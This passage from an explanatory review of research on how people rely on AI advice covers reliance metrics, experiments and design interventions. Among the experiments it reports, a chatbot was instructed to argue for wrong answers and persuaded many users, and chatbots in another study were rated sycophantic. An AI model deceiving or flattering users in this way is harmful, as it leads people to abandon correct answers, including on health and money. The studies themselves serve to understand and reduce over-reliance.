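Both numbers are necessary because one can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples went with a higher RAIR than explanations that listed features, but also with a lower RSR than no explanation. A single figure would have combined the gain and the loss. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a single percentage for appropriate reliance, which rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another when the system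 explained its advice. The study then splits the figure by whether the advice was right, and warns against reading the rise as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow both right and wrong advice, and the percentage rose because most of the advice was right.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where a person's first answer matched the advice, for two reasons. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the system or on themselves. If they change it, it is doubtful that "reliance" describes what happened. Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason for recording the first answer, which is that leading someone to abandon a right answer is worse than failing to correct a wrong one.

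This makes the measures cleaner, but they miss the effect of an AI confirming someone's mistake. If the woman in the ibuprofen example already thought the tablet was fine when the chatbot mistakenly agreed, her case would count towards neither RAIR nor RSR, even though the chatbot's agreement may have stopped her from ringing a pharmacist. The trainee has 8 such cases in 100, and if the system's agreement made her more confident in those answers, neither of her scores would reflect it.

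### Why 78 is not good enough, and 80 is not either

The trainee gets 60 answers right without the system and 78 with it. But if she had followed every recommendation instead of checking them, she would have got 80 right, with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of zero.

Schemmer and colleagues treat RAIR and RSR as matters of degree, but they reserve "appropriate reliance" for a yes-or-no test, which requires the person with advice to score higher than both the person alone and the system alone. The trainee fails this test, and so does someone who follows every recommendation, because they score 80, the same as the system. To pass with her RAIR unchanged, the trainee would have to resist 9 of the 12 wrong recommendations instead of 6.

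Under this test, the trainee's reliance can become appropriate when the system gets worse, even if she is no better at judging advice. If she used a system that was right in only 60 cases, with errors independent of hers, both would be right in 36 cases and each would be the only one right in another 24. With the same RAIR and RSR as before, she would score 36 + 18 + 12 = 66, more than the 60 either would score alone, so her reliance would count as appropriate. The choice of test cases also matters, because it affects the system's accuracy. The system in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones with 86% accuracy, but they picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Participants therefore had a much lower accuracy to beat than they would have had on ordinary reviews, and they still did not beat it.

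Counting right answers also gives every error the same weight. The trainee corrects 6 of the system's errors but gets 8 cases wrong that the system got right. If the errors she corrects are on average over a third more serious than the ones she introduces, her 78 right answers are a better result than the system's 80. A pharmacy would want to know how serious both kinds of error are before telling her to stop checking.

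### Judging by the result or by the choice

Every measure described so far depends on knowing which answers turned out right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call reliance judged this way outcome-graded, and they think it is a bad standard. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then had an unlucky outcome. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical advice from a system, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. On the outcome-graded definition, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, although no one could have told the two cases apart.

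An alternative is strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting a recommendation is appropriate if the system could be expected to do better than the person, and rejecting it is appropriate if not. Someone who is right 60% of the time and follows a system that is right 99.999% of the time has relied on it appropriately, even when the system is wrong.

Fok and Weld point out that this does not specify what information the expectation is based on. If the trainee goes by past performance alone, she should always follow the system, so she can never outperform it. She could do better by also using the details of the case, as experienced photographers do when they override automatic exposure in snow. She could also use the recommendation itself, if she knew that the system rarely errs when it labels a prescription unsafe and errs more often when it labels one safe. An explanation would help her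 further only if it let her check the answer, which Fok and Weld think explanations rarely do.

They also complain that RAIR and RSR, like cruder measures, only assess how people handle advice, and good handling doesn't make up for weak skills. For example, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise every right answer. With its help, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%. Both rely on it perfectly, but Blake still gets nearly half the images wrong.

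Strategy-graded reliance is closer to informed reliance than outcome-graded reliance is, because it judges the choice by what someone could have known when making it. But Fok and Weld don't settle whose information counts. The chatbot's yes to ibuprofen was reasonable given what the woman typed, but not given her prescription. A person who follows the better adviser out of habit would also satisfy their definition without any understanding.

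### Relying too much, or on the wrong occasions

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) quantify the idea of grading reliance by strategy in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They start from a contradiction that the trainee illustrates. She scored below the system, which suggests she should have followed it more, but she accepted 70% of its wrong recommendations and rejected only 10% of its right ones, which suggests she should have followed it less.

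Their solution is to separate how often a person follows the system from how well they choose the occasions. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the system's answer when it differs from one's own, which for the trainee is 30 ÷ 44, the same as her switch fraction. They then compare four scores:

- The rational baseline is what a sensible person would get by always following the system or always following themselves, whichever is better. Here it is 80.
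- The rational benchmark is the most that anyone could get by choosing well between the two answers each time. If every case were distinguishable, it would be 48 + 32 + 12 = 92.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the most that anyone could get while switching exactly as often as the trainee did. With 30 switches, all of them put to good use, it is 48 + 30 + 12 = 90.
- Her actual score is 78.

The gap between 92 and 90 is the reliance loss, the loss from switching too often or too seldom. The gap between 90 and 78 is the discrimination loss, the loss from switching on the wrong occasions. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 12 here. Her reliance loss is then 0.17 and her discrimination loss is 1. She does under-rely, since her reliance level was 68% and the best level would have been 32 ÷ 44, or 73%. But this accounts for only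 2 of the 14 right answers she missed.

The benchmark of 92 is too generous, as Guo and colleagues recognise, because it assumes the ideal user can tell every good recommendation from a bad one, when some of the differences may be invisible. They therefore also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group. Suppose the trainee could usefully notice only whether a prescription involves a rare drug. Of the 44 disagreements, 30 involve common drugs, and the system is right in 28 of them. The other 14 involve rare drugs, and she is right in 10. The best policy is to follow the system on common drugs and her own judgement on rare ones, for a score of 48 + 28 + 10 = 86. That policy also takes 30 switches, so by this reckoning her reliance level is exactly right, and her shortfall of 8 correct answers is all discrimination loss.

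The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Telling people how accurate a system is may correct how often they follow it but do little to help them recognise its weak spots. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed a well-known experiment with law school admission questions, they agreed with the original researchers that people followed the system too often, but found that this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by combining their answers with the system's. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether people and the system could do much better together than the system alone.

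The framework covers only a choice between two ready-made answers, so it doesn't fit someone who settles on 7 days when the two answers are 4 and 8. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that any attempt to reduce one of the losses will probably affect the other.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, makes a similar separation. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to disagreements between a person and an AI system. Following right advice is a "hit" and following wrong advice is a "false alarm", so the hit rate is the same thing as RAIR, and the false alarm rate is 1 minus RSR. From these they calculate two quantities:

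sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.75) is about 0.67. Sensitivity measures how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who follows both equally often. The threshold measures a person's tendency to refuse advice, whatever its quality. It is negative for someone inclined to accept advice and positive for someone inclined to refuse it.

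The trainee's d′ is 0.67 and her c is −0.34, so she can partly tell right advice from wrong and leans towards accepting it. (In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, real people leaned towards rejecting it.) With the same sensitivity and the best possible threshold, she would accept about 96% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice she disagreed with, and would score about 80.4. This is barely better than accepting all advice, because her judgement is too weak for much checking to improve her score. If her sensitivity rose to 1.5, she would reject more than half of the wrong advice at the best threshold and score about 84.

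The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following wrong advice did four times as much harm as refusing right advice, the trainee should lean towards refusal, with c at about +0.6. Her threshold of −0.34 is too strict if all errors are equally harmful, but too lenient if dispensing a dangerous combination is the much worse error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people correcting errors in AI-assisted work, defines over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. This is probably the most useful definition for medicine and law, where the two kinds of error are seldom equally harmful, but someone has to quantify the harms to use it.

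Accuracy alone can't separate discrimination from threshold. Someone who accepted 30 of the 32 right recommendations and all 12 wrong ones would score 78, the same as the trainee, but with a far lower threshold and less discrimination. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies comparing AI system designs miss such shifts if they report only accuracy and agreement. The z-score is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1, and such rates are common when a person has seen only a few wrong recommendations. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total number of right recommendations, and does the same for false alarms and wrong recommendations.

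### Calibration of the system and of the user

People often decide whether to follow an AI's recommendation by comparing its confidence with their own. This works only if both are calibrated, meaning that confidence matches accuracy.

Suppose the system gives 50 of its recommendations 90% confidence and the other 50 70% confidence. If it is right in 45 of the first group and 35 of the second, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The trainee also writes down her confidence in her first answers. She is 90% sure of 50 and gets 35 right, and 60% sure of the other 50 and gets 25 right. Her confidence is badly calibrated, since she is 75% sure on average but right 60% of the time.

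If she is 90% sure and the system, which disagrees, is 70% sure, their stated confidence suggests she should keep her answer. She would then expect to be right about 79% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. But she is right only 70% of the time when she feels 90% sure, and the system is well calibrated, so its answer is just as likely to be right as hers.

Good calibration does not guarantee useful guidance. A system that attached 80% confidence to all 100 recommendations, and was right in 80, would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the user identify the 20 to reject. Users' confidence in the system, as distinct from their confidence in themselves, can also be miscalibrated, as it was for the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

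### What the studies cover

Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 10 used the traditional view, 10 the appropriateness view and 2 the dominance view. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR and 8 under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has no agreed measure. Results from different experiments are hard to compare, because the same trainee can be judged very differently depending on the formula used.

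Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly paid online crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI system. A crowd worker who guesses whether a hotel review is fake has little to lose and little expertise for judging the AI's advice, so crowd workers' RAIR and RSR may be a poor guide to a radiologist's.

RAIR, RSR and the measures built on them also require the person's answer before seeing the advice, which is seldom recorded outside the laboratory. From an ordinary log of recommendations and final decisions, a hospital could work out that the trainee's final decisions shared 70% of the system's errors, but not that she would have made more than half of those errors anyway. Berger and colleagues addressed this for some datasets by comparing people who had advice with a separate group who did not, but this gives only a group average. Asking for an answer first can also change how people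 rely on the advice. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on predicting re-arrest, people who answered before seeing the advice had a reliance level closer to the best one than people who saw it straight away, so such experiments may partly measure the effect of asking first.

These measures fit chatbots worst. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a conversation has no single moment of advice, that a user may adopt half an answer, and that many questions people ask have no agreed right answer. They suggest tracking how much of a chatbot's text users keep in their final version, or how often users check its sources. For open-ended uses, they propose counting reliance as appropriate if the person relied on the chatbot and achieved the outcome they wanted, which may have to be measured days or weeks later. That would make the question answerable for personal advice, but it brings back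 the problem of luck. A woman who takes ibuprofen with her blood thinner because a chatbot mistakenly said she could would count as having relied on it appropriately if she felt better and didn't bleed.

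## How well people judge AI advice in experiments

People can seldom tell from a conversation alone whether an AI system is giving them good advice, but they learn if someone tells them afterwards whether it was right. The clearest evidence comes from four experiments in which Jones, Wong and colleagues controlled how often a chatbot was wrong (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026).

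Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence in each answer. Participants got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. The instructions warned everyone that the chatbot might not always be correct.

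The first two experiments had 123 and 128 psychology students at an American university, and the fifth question was one on which they had little confidence in their answer (just over 20% on average). In the third experiment, 203 students talked with the chatbot. For them the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot was always arguing for a mistake. Some students saw the right answer after each conversation and others did not. These are the shares who switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation:

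| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Unsure, saw right answers | Unsure, did not see them | Sure and right, saw right answers | Sure and right, did not see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Students who saw the right answers relied much less on a chatbot that had misled them. For students who didn't see them, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). Even with feedback, students who had just watched the chatbot fail four times still followed it 61% of the time when they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. On a two-option question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because one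 can pick the other answer, but most of these students didn't do that.

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, and that reliance fell only when people saw it make mistakes. They had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the chatbot more as it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online switched to the chatbot's answer in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before they had any record to judge it by. That is less alarming than it sounds, since the chatbot was right in most of those disagreements. In the group where it had an even chance of being right, people switched in 74% of disagreements.

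### What a user's own knowledge is worth

Users who already know something about the question are harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements from the four experiments and estimated that a chatbot arguing for a falsehood persuades 82% of people who are right but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who are right and 90% confident. When the chatbot is right and the person is wrong, the estimates are 83% at 50% confidence and 77% at 90%. A chatbot therefore persuades confident people about 17 percentage points more often when it is right than when it is wrong, but there is almost no difference for unsure people, who are presumably the most likely to ask.

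Confidence was also a poor sign of being right, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so confidence is probably a better guide in everyday matters. Still, a user who resists advice because they feel sure may be resisting a correction. Participants who rated themselves as experienced in physics, logic or probability did not resist the chatbot more than others did, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted it slightly more.

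Some participants noticed that the chatbot was unreliable and followed it anyway. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed it 61% of the time. In the second, where nobody saw the right answers, students correctly estimated that the always-right chatbot had made fewer mistakes than the other two, but relied on all three equally. Skitka's students in the flight simulator also followed an automated aid that they underrated. People in both chatbot experiments had some of the understanding that informed reliance requires, but it didn't affect what they did. They were also bad at working out why the chatbot was wrong. Someone had always instructed it to mislead them, but they thought honest errors were about as likely an explanation.

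The figures from these experiments are probably higher because participants earned nothing for being right and because the chatbot's task was to persuade them of an assigned answer, which an ordinary assistant isn't meant to do.

### Saying "I don't know"

Participants in those experiments had to choose an answer, but in everyday life people can often decline to. The woman with back pain, for example, can leave the ibuprofen in its box because she doesn't know enough to take it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI advice makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

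The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would get them wrong. They looked for details too minor for anyone to have written about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. Stronger models were often right on all but the hardest question, so the experiments measure what people do when a wrong answer is available, not how often AI systems err.

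Without AI, people declined 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in a repeat of it. When they could ask the AI, they declined 6% and 3%. A later experiment with 843 people added money. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder on every question. Per hundred questions, the results were:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
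|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| AI, no money | 11 | 87 | 2 |
| No AI, money | 27 | 32 | 41 |
| AI, money | 16 | 76 | 8 |

Access to the AI more than doubled the number of wrong answers. It must also have stopped some people from giving right ones, since the group with AI attempted more questions and still got fewer right. People did a little better when they stood to lose money. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more right. But at those rates they lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI, and they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

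In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated theirs at 30 out of 100 on average, and people with AI rated theirs at 76. When money was at stake, the averages were slightly closer, at 38 and 74. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, like an AI summary above search results. When no money was at stake, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who saw none.

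Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people who followed it can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. This doesn't seem to follow, because the participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. Someone who has found chatbots right about most factual questions has some reason to expect a right answer to the next one. If we judge reliance by what people could have known when they chose, some of these participants relied on the AI reasonably and were unlucky.

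The effect of money is harder to dismiss, because the advice was the same whether or not people stood to lose by it. People did better with ten cents at stake, so those with nothing at stake must not have been judging the advice as well as they could. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude much the same, that AI advice reduces people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their ability to. They also point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, it would often be an improvement, because they would be giving a correct answer instead of none.

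### Preferring people but following the machine

Many people say they would rather have advice from a person than from AI. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* summarises a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but thought AI advice equally good when they only had to evaluate it. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study of 3,600 Americans in which investors preferred human analysts' forecasts.

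These preferences seem to have little effect on what people do once they receive the advice. In November 2026, pressetext's *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* reported a finding from City St George's, University of London, that disliking AI does not reduce its influence on people's decisions. Researchers there have studied the question with investment games, two of which Musso and Kappes (2023) describe. In these games, 138 and 578 people stated which kind of adviser they preferred, then made investments for real rewards over 32 or 26 rounds with advice from either an AI or a human. This design lets the researchers compare people's stated preferences with how much the advice influences them.

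*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports similar results from another set of experiments with real rewards. Its 1,176 participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's, and were more satisfied with them. Yet when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper's preferred explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. Whatever the reason, a user's statement that they don't trust AI is weak evidence that they treated its advice with care.

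In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared how 263 decision-makers responded to advice from chatbots and from humans. In the first conversation, people who disagreed with a chatbot switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for people who disagreed with a human adviser. By the fifth conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

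The human advisers, however, were at a disadvantage. They were other participants who knew no more about physics than the people they advised, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. An experiment with pharmacists as the advisers might well have a different result.

In a University of Bayreuth study, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds. One fund was better whatever happened in the market, so the right choice didn't depend on how much risk a person wanted to take. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by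 design* (2026), there were 3,700 participants, and the fall was from 64% to 34%. Human advisers with an incentive to persuade also moved people towards whichever fund they promoted, but by significantly less.

This experiment represents AI advice more fairly than one in which the chatbot always errs, because here it was sometimes right. The result is about as bad for users' ability to tell good advice from bad. Good and bad advice influenced participants by similar amounts, even though they earned more for choosing well, according to the University of Bayreuth's announcement (2026). Telling them that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice didn't weaken its influence.

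AI advice doesn't always change people's decisions, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Perhaps people defer less on questions that depend on their values, such as giving to charity, than on physics or fund fees.

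Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment with 440 people, who tended to be less confident in their own judgement when advice they believed came from an AI disagreed with them. Confidence fell more among those who rejected the advice than among those who took it. Someone who correctly overrules an AI may therefore be less sure of a right answer than before they asked.

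### Right advice that people miss

Besides accepting too much AI advice, people sometimes fail to benefit from good advice. The most striking example is a medical study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, who gave 1,298 people in the UK short scenarios written by doctors. Participants were asked what condition the patient might have and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

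When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right action in less than 45%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group and named relevant conditions less often.

Incomplete information from users explains part of the gap, but less than half. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of conversations, about twice as often as users put one in their final answers. So about 25 of the 60 points between 95% and 35% were lost before the chatbot answered, and about 35 were lost afterwards, when the user had seen the right suggestion,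 often beside wrong ones, and didn't adopt it.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since these models named a relevant condition nearly every time when given the full facts. A newer model would help mainly by asking for missing details and making its best suggestion easier to pick out. The participants were also describing someone else's invented symptoms. A person with real chest pain might describe it better, or might leave out something embarrassing.

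Jones and colleagues found a simpler kind of under-reliance. In their third experiment, some students had no conversation and received only a message saying which answer was correct. Among students who never saw the right answers, those whose own answer was wrong accepted a correct message in only 25% of disagreements, and those whose answer was right accepted a false one in 32%. In conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. Students who received only the message therefore often rejected correct advice, and they were no more likely to accept it than false advice. Conversation made students more willing to accept both kinds of advice, but especially correct advice, so hearing the arguments helped them tell the difference. Different students saw the correct and the false advice. All of them had felt confident in their own answer, which is one reason so few accepted an unexplained message.

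*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, tended towards gains. When the person was better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

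Few of those experiments used chatbots like today's, so the averages are out of date, but the reason behind the last result probably still holds. A person who is better than the AI at a task can usually see where it has gone wrong, while a person who is worse often overrules it when it is right. As AI systems overtake people at more kinds of decisions, users will need to be more selective about overruling them for their corrections to help.

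### Checking in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, people question chatbots fairly often. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two large collections of real conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified 28.7% of those replies as scrutiny, meaning the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without doing either.

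That is more checking than the laboratory results might suggest, but the collections leave out any answer that the user didn't reply to. If the woman with back pain reads that ibuprofen is fine and closes the window, she isn't in the data, whether she then takes the tablet or rings a pharmacist. A user who looks the answer up elsewhere and then returns to the conversation with a new question counts as having accepted it. The conversations come from people who shared them publicly or agreed to let researchers collect them, and scrutiny was concentrated in some of the conversations.

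The 28.7% figure also does not show whether users questioned the answers that deserved it. Biswas and Lin did not test whether the chatbots' claims were true, so a user who disputed a correct answer counts the same as one who caught an error. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is also asking the source they doubt. Users often had little else to go on within the conversation, as only 1.33% of the chatbots' answers contained a web address, although 31.9% used language that appealed to research, experts or some other authority.

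### What one can presume about an ordinary user

If all we know about a user is that they were unsure of something, asked a chatbot and got a fluent answer, we can reasonably presume that they would probably have followed it, right or wrong. A general warning that the system makes mistakes should change this presumption very little, since the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had such a warning. The same goes for the user's statement that they are sceptical of AI.

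Long experience with a system is better evidence, but only if the user found out which advice was good. A forecaster sees the next day whether it rained, while a loan officer learns years later which borrowers defaulted and never learns whether the applicants the system rejected would have repaid. Most people who ask a chatbot about their medicines have even less chance to find out whether the advice was good. Presuming that a regular user knows the system's weaknesses therefore requires some reason to think they learned of its errors.

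These findings don't justify presuming that a particular person couldn't judge the advice. Even small payments and prompt feedback improved people's judgement, as did knowing the subject. In the third experiment, the chatbot was wrong every time and nobody told the students so, yet 52% of those who were confident and correct kept their answers. An average across students can't show whether a particular user would have done the same.

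The experiments also don't show how often ordinary users come to harm, because researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice about painkillers in one of every 200 conversations. A user who always follows its advice is misled once in 200 conversations, no matter how many people followed the advice in an experiment where all of it was bad. A user who overrules the chatbot whenever they feel doubtful may well do worse.

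Jones and colleagues also told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted to it. Their purpose required this, but it ruled out what a sensible person would do first. Marcoccia and colleagues let people consult other sources but didn't record who did. The woman with the ibuprofen has a pharmacist's number, a leaflet in the box, and much more than ten cents to lose. An experiment on film trivia can't show whether that would make her check, and it would be unethical to give people dangerous advice about their own medicines in an experiment.

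## What an AI system can do to help users rely on it well

Designers can change what users see next to a recommendation and what they have to do before accepting it. Researchers have tested many such changes, and most mainly raise or lower users' willingness to follow advice, regardless of its quality. The better ones also help users tell good advice from bad.

### Explanations

Explanations may not help people spot mistakes in AI advice, although developers began adding them in the hope that people would follow the reasoning and do so. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, gave people advice from a system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and people who saw them did no better than those who saw only the system's confidence.

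Chatbots now explain most of their answers unasked. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect on 308 US adults, who each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta suggested an answer to each, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither, and never told participants which answers were right. These are the shares who ended up agreeing with Theta:

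| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When answers came alone, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. It also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

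*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that an explanation of a wrong answer can persuade people because studying each explanation takes effort. People instead judge the system's overall competence, and the mere presence of an explanation makes the system seem more competent.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for this in an experiment where 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI's advice was wrong half the time, and about half the participants saw which features of the car had influenced the advice. People who found the system more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. People who held either belief more strongly tended to abandon right answers for the system's wrong ones more often. Among people with similar beliefs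 about competence and responsibility, those who found the system more transparent tended to make fewer such mistakes. In standardised units, the direct effect of perceived transparency on these mistakes was −0.26, and the effects through competence and responsibility were +0.21 and +0.22. The total was +0.17, meaning more mistakes overall.

These figures describe how people's beliefs correlated with their choices, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. Participants reported their beliefs after finishing the task, and some who had followed the system may have rated it highly to justify that choice. The explanations themselves made little difference, as the correlation between receiving them and making harmful changes was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The experiment suggests a plausible way that explanations can mislead, but it doesn't show that they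 did much harm in this task.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations reduce over-reliance under some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) propose that people check an AI's answer when doing so is worth the effort. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the task was hard, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's prediction, because checking the explanation was easier than solving the maze. When the explanation was hard to understand, people used it less and over-relied more. Over-reliance also fell when a right answer earned a larger bonus.

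Something similar happened by accident in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. When wrong answers came with no explanation, people agreed 73% of the time, so a visible contradiction did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect.

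An explanation should therefore contain something that the user can compare with what they know. "Ibuprofen reduces inflammation, which often contributes to back pain" is true but gives the woman on rivaroxaban nothing to check. "Ibuprofen is suitable for you because you don't take anything that affects bleeding" states an assumption that she can see is false if she remembers the warning card she carries.

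### Sources and stated uncertainty

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links alone had a better effect than explanations alone. They raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Links therefore helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, but only to a limited extent, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. All the links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages. A chatbot that cites broken or irrelevant pages could make a wrong answer more convincing, since several participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

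Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the system is right. With links alone, people were right 73% of the time when Theta was right and 32% when it was wrong. With an explanation added, those rates were 80% and 23%. If they held for other systems, adding an explanation would help people get more answers right whenever the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Current chatbots do much better than that on ordinary factual questions, so a developer who wanted people to get the most answers right would keep the explanation, while one who was mainly worried about rare but dangerous errors might leave it out.

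A chatbot can also state its uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less and were right more often, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify* that participants with AI help were still less accurate overall than those without it.

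Expressions of doubt help users tell right advice from wrong only if they are more common where the system is more often wrong. Overstated confidence can also cause under-reliance once users notice it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a calibrated assistant and an overconfident one, and told users after each question whether the advice had been right. Users of the overconfident assistant more often reported low trust, and users with low trust rejected more of the right advice.

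### Warnings and disclosed limits

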